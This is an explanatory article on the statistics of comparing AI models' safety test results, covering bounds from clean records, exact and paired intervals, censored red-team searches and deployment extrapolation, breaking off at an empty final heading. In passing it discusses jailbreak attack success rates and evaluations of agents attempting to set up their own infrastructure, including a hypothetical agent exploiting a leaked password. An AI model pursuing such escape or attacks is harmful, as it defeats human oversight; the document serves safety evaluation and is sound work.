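# Comparing the safety of AI models when risk estimates are intervals

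## Why safety estimates come as intervals

Developers test AI models for unsafe behaviour before release, and governments, journalists and customers use the results to compare models. Usually, an evaluator gives the model a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, tasks or attacks and counts the responses that break a rule, such as instructions for making a weapon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes many of these measures as proxies for the risk people care about, because evaluators don't carry out real biological attacks to measure biological risk.

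A popular model will answer millions of prompts, but an evaluator can test it on only a small sample. Another sample would have produced a somewhat different number of failures. The test therefore supports a range of plausible failure rates, or an upper limit on the rate. When failures are rare, that range can be many times wider than the rate itself.

### The quantity behind the count

The *failure rate* of a model is the probability that it behaves unsafely on an input from a stated distribution. This rate depends on both the model and the distribution. A chatbot will probably fail more often on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its refusals) than on homework questions. The *test distribution* is the distribution of prompts, tasks or attacks from which the evaluator draws test items.

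Safety estimates depend on chance in two ways. The evaluator tests only a sample of inputs, and a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) isolates the randomness in the wording by holding one prompt fixed and examining how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. This likelihood can vary with temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. In the paper's worked example, no harmful answers were observed at a temperature of 0.7 and four were observed at 1.0. The definition of the failure rate should therefore include the model's settings.

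A *judge* also has to decide whether each response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or, often, another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the criteria it stands in for, such as an expert's reading of company policy. If a judge misses half of the unsafe responses and makes no other mistakes, the measured failure rate will be half the true rate. A longer test makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

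For deliberate attacks, evaluators usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals, such as harmful requests, that the judge counts as met under a stated rule for counting attempts. The rule can change the rate a lot. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the success rate is 1% when the attacker gets one try per goal and 9.6% when the attacker gets ten and any success counts.

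The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the evaluator wants to estimate, including the inputs, the conditions and the definition of failure. It is easy to lose track of. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reports 328 test prompts and four cases in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the four cases are prompts, not responses. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, but the card doesn't report enough to calculate the rate per response.

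### What the 95% refers to

If model A fails 0 times in 300 trials and model B fails 3 times in 3,000, their observed failure rates are 0% and 0.1%. A ranking by these rates would put A first.

A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. *Coverage* is the share in which the method actually captures it, which can differ from the stated share. An *upper bound* is a one-sided limit that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed, given the assumptions. A one-sided 95% upper bound allows a 5% chance of understating the risk, while a two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

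The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true rate. Once an evaluator has computed a particular interval, say 0.02% to 0.29%, the true rate is either in it or not, and the method doesn't assign a probability to either case. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, meant them as a guide to action. Someone who always acts as if the true value is inside the interval will be wrong about 5% of the time in the long run.

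Few people read intervals this way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers marked six statements about a 95% interval as true or false. The questionnaire's designers considered all six false, but only about 2% of respondents marked them all false. Experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, and it does seem a bit harsh to count "we can be 95% confident" as an error. A common mistake across the studies was to think the interval had a 95% probability of containing the true value. Another was to expect 95% of future results to fall inside it. For averages, the share in simulations is closer to 83%, because the new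 result has its own sampling error.

The interval also reflects only sampling variation. Chouldechova and colleagues' main complaint about comparisons of attack success rates is that error bars don't correct for a biased judge or a mismatch between two tests.

### The bound from a clean record

A *clean record* is a test with no observed failure, like model A's. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single trial passes is 1 − p, and the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

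(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. The true rate could still be higher, but a model with a higher rate would have had less than a one in twenty chance of completing the test without a failure.

Taking logarithms of the exact formula gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*, and for model A it gives 1.00%. With only 30 trials it gives 10%, compared with 9.5% from the exact formula, and the gap widens with fewer trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 patients. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for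 their series of keyhole operations.

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI benchmarks. AdvBench, a public collection of adversarial prompts, has 520 items, so a model that passes them all has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one in 174. By the same formula, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure to get the bound below 1%, 2,995 to get it below 0.1% and 29,956 to get it below 0.01%. People who certify software encountered this rapid growth in the number of trials long ago. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

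These intervals depend on counting trials properly. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial if an expert adapts each probe to the model's last reply. A reported harm rate of 0% is useless without the number of trials. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. This supports the statement most readers want, that a 95% *credible interval* contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the prior and the model of the data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters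 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For model A, 95% of that distribution lies below 0.99%, the same as the classical bound to two decimals.

So anyone who reads A's confidence bound as a probability gets roughly the right number if they started out thinking a failure rate of 50% was as likely as one of 0.5%. That is an odd belief about a modern chatbot. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume little, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and lowers A's bound to about 0.64%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when the count is zero. They recommend putting what one knows into the prior: "It is better to be candid than conservative". This is difficult in AI safety because a developer and a regulator may not agree on what they know.

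### The exact interval for any count

Model B has three failures, so the clean-record formula does not apply to it. The general method is the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934. Write k for the number of failures that the evaluator saw, and X for the number that a fresh test of n trials would produce. The upper end U and the lower end L are the solutions of

P(X ≤ k, if the failure rate is U) = 0.025

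P(X ≥ k, if the failure rate is L) = 0.025

where the chance of exactly i failures at rate p is C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. In words, U is a rate so high that a result as good as this one, or better, would happen only 2.5% of the time. L is a rate so low that a result as bad as this one, or worse, would happen only 2.5% of the time. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, drop L and put 0.05 in place of 0.025.

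With no failures, L is 0 and U is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, note that this U is about 3.69/n, compared with 3/n under the one-sided rule. Model A's "95% upper limit" is therefore 0.99% if one-sided and 1.22% if two-sided, so a reader comparing figures from two developers needs to know which convention each used.

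The method is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and usually higher, because failures come in whole numbers and the method cannot hit 95% exactly. At 100 trials, Agresti and Coull found that its coverage averaged 96.5%, compared with 95.1% for the approximate Wilson score interval. They prefer Wilson, as do Bowyer and colleagues, who also recommend Bayesian intervals.

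Wilson's coverage can fall to about 84% when the true failure rate is very close to zero, however long the test. The intervals that miss the true rate there lie too high, so they overstate the risk. The choice of method hardly matters for model A, where Wilson's upper end is 1.26%. Still, Clopper-Pearson guarantees its coverage at every failure rate, which is a decent reason for a regulator to favour it.

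Most introductory textbooks teach a method that should be avoided here. It uses the *standard error*, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For an observed failure rate r in n trials, the estimated standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), and the interval is r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This assumes that repeated estimates would follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. They do not when failures are few, because the count cannot go below zero and the distribution has a long upper tail.

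For model B, the standard error is 0.058 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.01% to 0.21%, so it includes impossible negative rates and its upper end is well below that of the exact interval. Model A's interval is worse because the observed rate is 0, which makes the standard error 0 and shrinks the interval to a single point, as if 300 trials were enough to prove that the model never fails.

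Running more trials does not reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) use a true rate of 0.5%, which they consider realistic for manufacturing defects. The textbook 95% interval contains this rate in 94.5% of tests with 591 trials, but in only 79.2% of tests with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all tests. The upper end of their interval is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so at 592 their intervals all miss the true rate.

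### Models A and B

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures / trials | 0 / 300 | 3 / 3,000 |
| Observed failure rate | 0% | 0.10% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 0.99% | 0.26% |
| Two-sided 95% interval, Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| Two-sided 95% interval, textbook method | 0% to 0% | −0.01% to 0.21% |

Model A, which had no observed failures, has the worse upper bound, by a factor of almost four. Readers who know only the rule of three can easily get this comparison wrong, because the rule applies to A but not to B. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers may end up mixing methods. Comparing A's 3/300 = 1% with B's observed 0.1% mixes an upper bound with a point estimate and makes A look ten times worse than B.

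The counts don't show which model is safer. A could be several times safer than B or several times more dangerous. If A's true failure rate were 0.1%, the same as B's observed rate, it would still have a 74% chance of no failures in 300 trials. If its true rate were 0.5%, that chance would be 22%.

If the trials in both tests were independent, B is better tested than A. It has ten times as many trials, so its interval is much narrower. A's higher bound reflects its short test and is not evidence of bad behaviour.

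The two upper bounds are directly comparable only if both tests measured the same thing. If A was tested on 300 expert jailbreaks and B on 3,000 everyday requests, or if B's judge was stricter, 0.99% and 0.26% are upper bounds on different quantities.

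## What different kinds of bound say about risk

Model B's upper bound of 0.26% is well below model A's 0.99%, so it is tempting to conclude that B is safer. That would be a mistake even if both evaluators used the same test distribution and the same judge. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. B's failure rate is at most 0.26%.
2. A's failure rate is at most 0.99%.
3. The model with the lower upper bound has the lower failure rate.
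4. Therefore B has the lower failure rate.

Both bounds are sound, apart from a 5% chance of error in each. Premise 3 is false, because an upper bound doesn't show how far below it a model's true rate lies. A's true rate could be 0.01% and B's 0.2%, and both bounds would still be correct.

One model may have a lower upper bound than another only because it was tested more. Suppose an evaluator tests the same model under two names, and it never fails. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99% after 300 trials under the first name and 0.10% after 3,000 trials under the second. Comparing these bounds would wrongly rank the model as safer under the second name.

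The simplest way to show that A is less safe than B is to show that the lower bound on A's failure rate is above B's upper bound. But a test record with no failures gives a lower bound of zero, so these tests can't show that A is less safe than another model until A fails at least once. Upper bounds can still be used to rank models by the failure rate each has been shown to stay below. If a customer requires a failure rate below 0.5% and only B has been shown to meet it, that is a decent reason to choose B or to test A for longer.

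More independent trials will narrow a sampling bound on an average failure rate. Evaluators also report "bounds" that come from failed searches for an attack, from a model of how people will use the system, or from data with gaps. A longer test may do little to narrow some of these.

### Failed searches

A *red team*, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, searches for failures and changes its attacks as it learns, rather than sampling prompts at random. One working jailbreak proves that the model has a weakness, but it doesn't show how often the model fails, because the red team chose the input for its effect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimised search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice.

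If the search fails, the evaluator learns only that the budget was too small for this method to succeed. Statisticians call such a result a *censored observation*. The standard example is a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that these patients lived for at least, say, five years. Similarly, a red team that gives up after 200 attempts knows only that success would have taken more than 200, if it came at all. This is why Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, put a "greater than" sign before the attack cost of any model they could not break.

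*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows the medical method for such data, the Kaplan-Meier estimator. It counts how many attack strategies a red team tries on each harmful task before the first one works. The estimated share of tasks that survive s strategies is

S(s) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ)

where nₖ is the number of unbroken tasks on which the red team tries a k-th strategy, and dₖ is the number that fall to it. Suppose a red team starts with ten tasks and breaks two with its first strategy. It then runs out of money for three of the others, and its second strategy breaks one of the remaining five. The estimated survival is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so two strategies break an estimated 36% of tasks. Simply counting three broken tasks out of ten would give 30%, because it treats the three abandoned searches as if they had continued and failed. The estimate assumes that the abandoned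 tasks were no harder or easier than the others, and it stops at the largest budget anyone tried.

A red team's results can sometimes show which of two models was harder to break. If the team breaks A after 50 attempts and fails to break B in 500, B was harder for that team on that occasion. If it breaks A after 500 attempts but gives up on B after 100, the results don't show which was harder. They also don't show this if the team breaks neither model, however many attempts it makes on each. For example, if it stops after 500 attempts on A and 100 on B, both models might have broken on attempt 501.

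Equal budgets help but are not the norm. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares attack methods, notes that using the same dataset and judge does not equalise the resources behind each attack, and that many evaluations keep each method's original search settings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results can also depend on who is on the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Two teams that make the same number of attempts may therefore put in very different amounts of effort.

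More searching reduces uncertainty only within the area searched. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that an attacker working inside a benchmark will not find a harm that developers left out of it. In a current open-weight model, he found harms that appeared with non-English prompts and that English benchmarks missed.

A failed search can still provide evidence of safety. Kaur shows that the value of a result depends on how differently safe and unsafe models would have performed. If a red team would almost certainly have broken an unsafe model, its failure is good evidence that the model is safe. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence, however high its success rate. For harms that an unsafe model would commit often, a benchmark run with no failures can outweigh a single reproduced failure. But Kaur audited eight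 evaluation suites and found that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

### Estimating rare failures

Nazeri and colleagues use a search to raise the lower bound above zero. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a *token*, a word or piece of a word. The model assigns each branch a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. The program explores a small part of the tree. Whenever the judge marks a partial answer as harmful, the program counts every continuation as harmful too and adds the probability of that partial answer to a running total.

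Exploring more of the tree can only increase the total, so the total found so far is a true lower bound on the probability of an answer that the judge would call harmful. The bound needs no confidence level. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search by comparing the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then favouring branches where the activity is more like that of the harmful ones. If this guides the search poorly, the bound will be lower but still valid.

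One experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, by asking it for the ingredients of a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling produced no harmful answers, and the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0% to about 5%. The tree search, at its best setting, gave a lower bound of about one in 1.7 million on the probability of a harmful answer. On a milder prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, the best lower bound was about one in 33 trillion. That bound proves that a harmful answer is possible, but it hardly matters as a measure of risk.

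The upper end of the interval did not improve in either case. One model is shown to be less safe than another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound, and one in 1.7 million is far below 5%. The method also covers one prompt at a time and needs the model's token probabilities, which an outside evaluator may not have. The judge in both experiments was just a list of three chemical names.

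*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the rate itself. The rare event it studies is a model picking one particular token as the most likely continuation of a random input, which has a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one in a billion event can be split into nine events that each have a one in ten chance, given that the one before has happened.

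The method starts with many of the model's internal states and keeps those that pass a threshold for how close the target token is to being selected. It then makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares of states that pass each threshold.

Parulekar and Liu checked the estimates against true probabilities, which came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Methods that search through input text often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. An older method called QLD, which recombines parts of internal states, tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

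Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true probability q with the penalty

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high. At α = 2 it costs nearly five times as much. Splitting won or nearly tied at 1.5, and QLD won at 2 because it erred on the high side. An evaluator who worries mainly about missing a danger might therefore prefer the less accurate method.

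These experiments were very different from tests of a commercial chatbot. The models had only one to four layers, the inputs were random tokens, and some of the internal states that the method reaches may not correspond to any text. The "true" probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four cases of a one in a billion event. Parulekar and Liu present their figures as estimates, not certified bounds. If two models' estimates differ by less than the method's usual error, we can't tell which model has the lower risk.

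### Bounds that assume a model of deployment

The chance of a disaster over months of use depends on the failure rate per trial, but also on how many attempts people or agents make and whether they can build on earlier ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* works this out for AI agents that attempt a dangerous task with several steps, such as setting up their own infrastructure.

Agents complete such tasks so rarely that evaluators learn little from testing complete runs. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues divided tasks into milestones and ran an agent ten times from a prepared state before each one. On a task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Failure is the safe outcome here, so all 40 of each model's runs were safe. Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds.

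*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses the same record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The number depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Under *full reset*, any failure sends the agent back to the start, so it needs four successes in a row. Under *full retention*, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and needs only four successes in total.

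The calculation starts with the highest success rate compatible with the record. If the agent has the same chance at every milestone, the clean-record formula gives a rate of 8.8% for 40 responses. At that rate, four successes in a row have a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. In a series of B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 points. The chance of completing the task under full reset is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof based on the exact risk extends this limit to 185 attempts.

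Under full retention, the successes can be scattered among failures, which is much easier to achieve. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts, each with an 8.8% chance of success, and about 1.2% in eleven. So the same record is enough to certify only 10 attempts.

The number of clean responses also matters a lot:

| Clean responses at each of four milestones | Certified attempts, full reset (analytic bound) | Certified attempts, full retention |
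|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the length of a test roughly halves the highest success rate compatible with its results. Under full reset, the formula raises that rate to the fourth power, so the certified number of attempts grows by a factor of about 14 or 15 in the longer tests. Two identical agents with clean records could get 169 and 2,427 attempts because one evaluator ran a test twice as long. If that evaluator assumed full retention instead, the second agent's figure would fall to 19, and the agent with half the evidence would look almost nine times better.

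Many real tasks presumably fall between full reset and full retention, with checkpoints that save some of the progress. When the stakes are higher, the two extremes require very different amounts of testing. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean responses under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

More clean responses raise the certified number of attempts, but they don't test the *transport assumption*, which is that what the evaluator measured also holds in deployment. Here, an agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before, and not just on average. Suppose a task has two milestones, and in one campaign out of a hundred the agent finds a leaked password that lets it pass both. Testing each milestone from a fresh start would show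 a 1% success rate. The agent would have a 0.01% chance of completing the task in two attempts if the two successes were independent, but the true probability is 1%, a hundred times higher.

The assumption can also fail if the agent improves with practice or reaches states that the evaluator did not prepare. The model of the task can be wrong too, because the agent may find a route that skips a milestone. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone methods can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks. Evaluators could check for underestimates with complete runs on easier tasks, where successes are common enough to count.

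Two agents' certified figures are comparable only if both use the same task, milestones, reset rule, risk target and confidence level. Even then, the figures are only guarantees, so the agent with the lower figure may still be the safer one.

To extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment, Jones and colleagues instead use the *elicitation probability* of each query, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is often small but not zero, even for a jailbreak that seems to have failed. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that the top scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment.

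Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 misuse queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful as a warning to a developer, but they are too rough to rank two models whose forecasts differ by less than a factor of ten, and they come without a confidence level. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, which would break this assumption.

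### Partial identification

Some uncertainty would remain even after an infinitely long test. Suppose a developer runs a million prompts, and the judge gives no verdict on 5% of the responses because they are in a language it doesn't cover. Of the other 95%, the judge marks 0.2% as failures. The overall failure rate is then

0.2% × 0.95 + u × 0.05

where u is the unknown failure rate among the responses without a verdict. It could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is between 0.19% and 5.19%. The width of this range is 5 percentage points, exactly the share of missing verdicts. Running ten million prompts would not help, because the judge would again have no verdict on 5% of them.

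Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the term *partial identification* for cases where the data and assumptions confine a quantity to a set of values but can't narrow it to one, however large the sample. Sampling error, by contrast, shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

The usual remedy is to assume that the verdicts are *missing at random*, meaning that responses without a verdict are as likely to be unsafe as those with one. The estimate is then 0.2%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and Gaikwad's finding about non-English prompts is a specific reason to doubt it here.

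The developer can also make an intermediate assumption. If it assumes that responses without a verdict are at most ten times as likely to be unsafe as the others, the range shrinks to between 0.19% and 0.29%. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The statistician William Cochran, who helped to propose a similar worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954, later judged the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Manski would rather have researchers admit that they can't draw the conclusion they want. In this example, the best solution is to hire people who read the missing languages.

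Combining several sources can also narrow the range. Manski imagines three clinicians whose data put the survival rate of their patients between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three groups of patients have the same survival rate, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, from 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result. Evaluators could combine several incomplete tests of one model in the same way, as long as the tests measure the same failure rate.

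When failure rates are only partially identified, one model is safer than another if its whole range of possible rates lies below the other's. If the ranges overlap, more prompts of the same kind will not separate them. But researchers can sometimes bound the difference between two systems more tightly than either system's own risk. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) does this for decisions by humans and by an AI system. When the two disagree and the human's decision is followed, nobody observes what the AI's decision would have led to, so the AI's own risk remains uncertain. When they agree, the outcome is the same for both and the uncertainty cancels out of the difference. The bounds on the difference therefore tend to be narrow if they agree often.

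The same idea applies to two models that approve or block requests. If they agree on 98% of requests, their error rates can differ by at most 2 percentage points, even if nobody knows how many of the shared decisions were wrong. An evaluator who only wants to know which model makes fewer errors needs to label only the 2% of requests on which the models disagree.

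## When two intervals show that one model is safer

If one model's whole interval lies below another's, and both tests measured the same thing, that is good evidence that the first model is safer. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the data show a difference between the models, so overlap alone is not enough to conclude that neither model is safer.

Suppose model C fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts, and model D fails on 60 of another 1,000 from the same test distribution. Their 95% Wilson intervals run from 3.0% to 5.4% and from 4.7% to 7.6%. Both models could have a true failure rate of 5%, which lies inside both intervals. But then, by chance, C failed less often than its true rate and D failed more often. Either result alone would be unremarkable, but both together are less likely, and a reader who only checks for overlap ignores this.

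### The interval for the difference

To find out whether the failure rates differ, an evaluator should compute an interval for the difference and check whether it contains zero. If the two models answer separate prompts, their sampling errors are independent and the squares of the standard errors add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE_C² + SE_D²)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for language model evaluations, along with versions for when both models answer the same questions and when questions are related to each other. The underlying statistics are much older. A reader can apply the formula to two published reports if each gives a score and a standard error and both sets of questions are random samples from the same source.

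C's standard error is 0.62 percentage points and D's is 0.75, so the standard error of the difference is 0.97. The observed gap of 2 points is 2.05 standard errors (z = 2.05). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*, and a difference is significant at the 5% level when its p-value is below 0.05, which means a z above 1.96. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points. This is therefore a *resolved comparison*, meaning that the data are enough to rank the two models at the chosen error level, although D's extra risk could be tiny.

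When both models have the same standard error, s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side of its estimate, so the intervals separate only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so the difference is significant at the 5% level when the gap exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

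Waiting for the intervals to separate is therefore a much stricter test. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, gives a p-value of 0.006 for two 95% intervals that just touch. The stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more real differences. If the true rates were 4% and 6%, with 1,000 separate prompts per model, the two intervals would separate in only about a quarter of comparisons, while the interval for the difference would exclude zero in just over half. It isn't obvious that failing to identify the more dangerous model is better than raising a false alarm.

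*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless advises evaluators to "not declare a winner when intervals overlap". It also gives a formula for the probability that a ranking of two models is correct, based on the uncertainty in the difference between them. With the standard errors above, the formula gives a probability of about 98% that C is safer than D, so the paper's two recommendations conflict here.

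### Error bars made for comparison

Shorter error bars can make the overlap rule work. If both estimates have standard error s, bars that extend 1.39s on either side touch exactly when the gap between the estimates is 2.77s. These bars are 83.4% intervals, usually rounded to 84%. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences*, compared the overlap method with the standard test, and Cumming reports that they found more than 60 health science articles that relied on 95% intervals just touching. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that the 84% rule also works for some lopsided intervals. Intervals for low failure rates are lopsided too, so the rule may also work for them.

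The 84% rule depends on the standard errors being similar. If two models have similar failure rates but one was tested on ten times as many prompts, 84% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.08, so the intervals can be separate even when the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

In *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, Corotto wants researchers who compare averages to plot bars designed for that purpose. Cumming objects that readers will mistake them for ordinary 95% intervals and think the estimates are more precise than they are. He would keep the 95% bars and use a rule of thumb that the difference is significant at about the 5% level if the overlap is no more than half the average length of the overlapping arms. The rule requires at least ten items in each sample, and neither arm should be more than twice as long as the other. C and D are borderline, with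 an overlap of 0.7 points and arms of about 1.4 and 1.3. Publishing the interval for the difference avoids the need to judge by overlap.

For models A and B from the earlier sections, with 0 failures in 300 trials and 3 in 3,000, none of these visual rules is reliable, because the intervals have very different widths. The formula with standard errors is no better, because it gives A a standard error of zero. Its 95% interval for A's rate minus B's runs from −0.21 to 0.01 percentage points, so A comes very close to being classed as safer. Bowyer and colleagues mention a better method, Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines the two Wilson intervals. This interval runs from −0.29 to 1.17 points, so the comparison is far from resolved.

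### Testing both models on the same prompts

Now suppose C and D answered the same 1,000 prompts, with these results:

| | D fails | D passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C fails | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| C passes | 30 | 930 | 960 |

The failure rates are still 4% and 6%, but the evidence is stronger. The 30 prompts that both models fail and the 930 that both pass count equally toward each rate, so they cancel out of the difference. The gap comes entirely from the 40 *discordant pairs*, the prompts that only one model fails. If the models were equally safe, each would fail about 20 of these, but C fails 10 and D fails 30.

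*McNemar's test* measures how unusual that split is. With b failures only in C and c only in D, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (10 − 30)² / 40 = 10

The test statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, and a value of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common variant that subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring, to correct for counts being whole numbers. With this correction, the statistic here is 9.0, which doesn't change the conclusion.

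The standard error of the difference is now

√[((b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²) / n] = 0.63 points

and the 95% interval narrows from 0.1–3.9 points to 0.8–3.2 points. With separate prompts, an evaluator would need about 2,400 per model for the same precision. Pairing helps whenever the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If each tended to fail where the other passed, it would widen the interval, but Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even across unrelated models.

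Pairing requires the result for each prompt, which many reports leave out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as one model's own standard error, which can therefore serve as a rough substitute. The substitute happens to work well here (0.63 against 0.62 for C), but Wang's examples are coding and mathematics benchmarks, and safety tests may behave differently.

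When failures are rare, the number of discordant pairs (prompts on which only one model fails) matters more than the total number of prompts. The exact form of McNemar's test treats each discordant pair as a fair coin toss. If there are five discordant pairs and all favor the same model, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06. With six, it is 0.03. So if one model never fails, the other must fail on at least six of the same prompts before McNemar's test can show a difference at the 5% level, however many prompts are used.

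*Scam2Prompt* (2025) used McNemar's test to compare how safely models handle prompts that can lead them to output malicious web addresses. One analysis took the models' content filters into account, and another used only the 637 of 1,377 prompts that every model completed. The two analyses estimate different quantities. A customer who will use the models with their filters needs the first, because the second covers only prompts that got past every filter. Testing many pairs of models also makes false findings more likely, so the significance threshold should be stricter.

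Asking each model the same question several times can also help, because averaging the answers reduces the noise from the random choice of words, though not the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together reduce it to 2 to 4.

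### Repeated runs and related prompts

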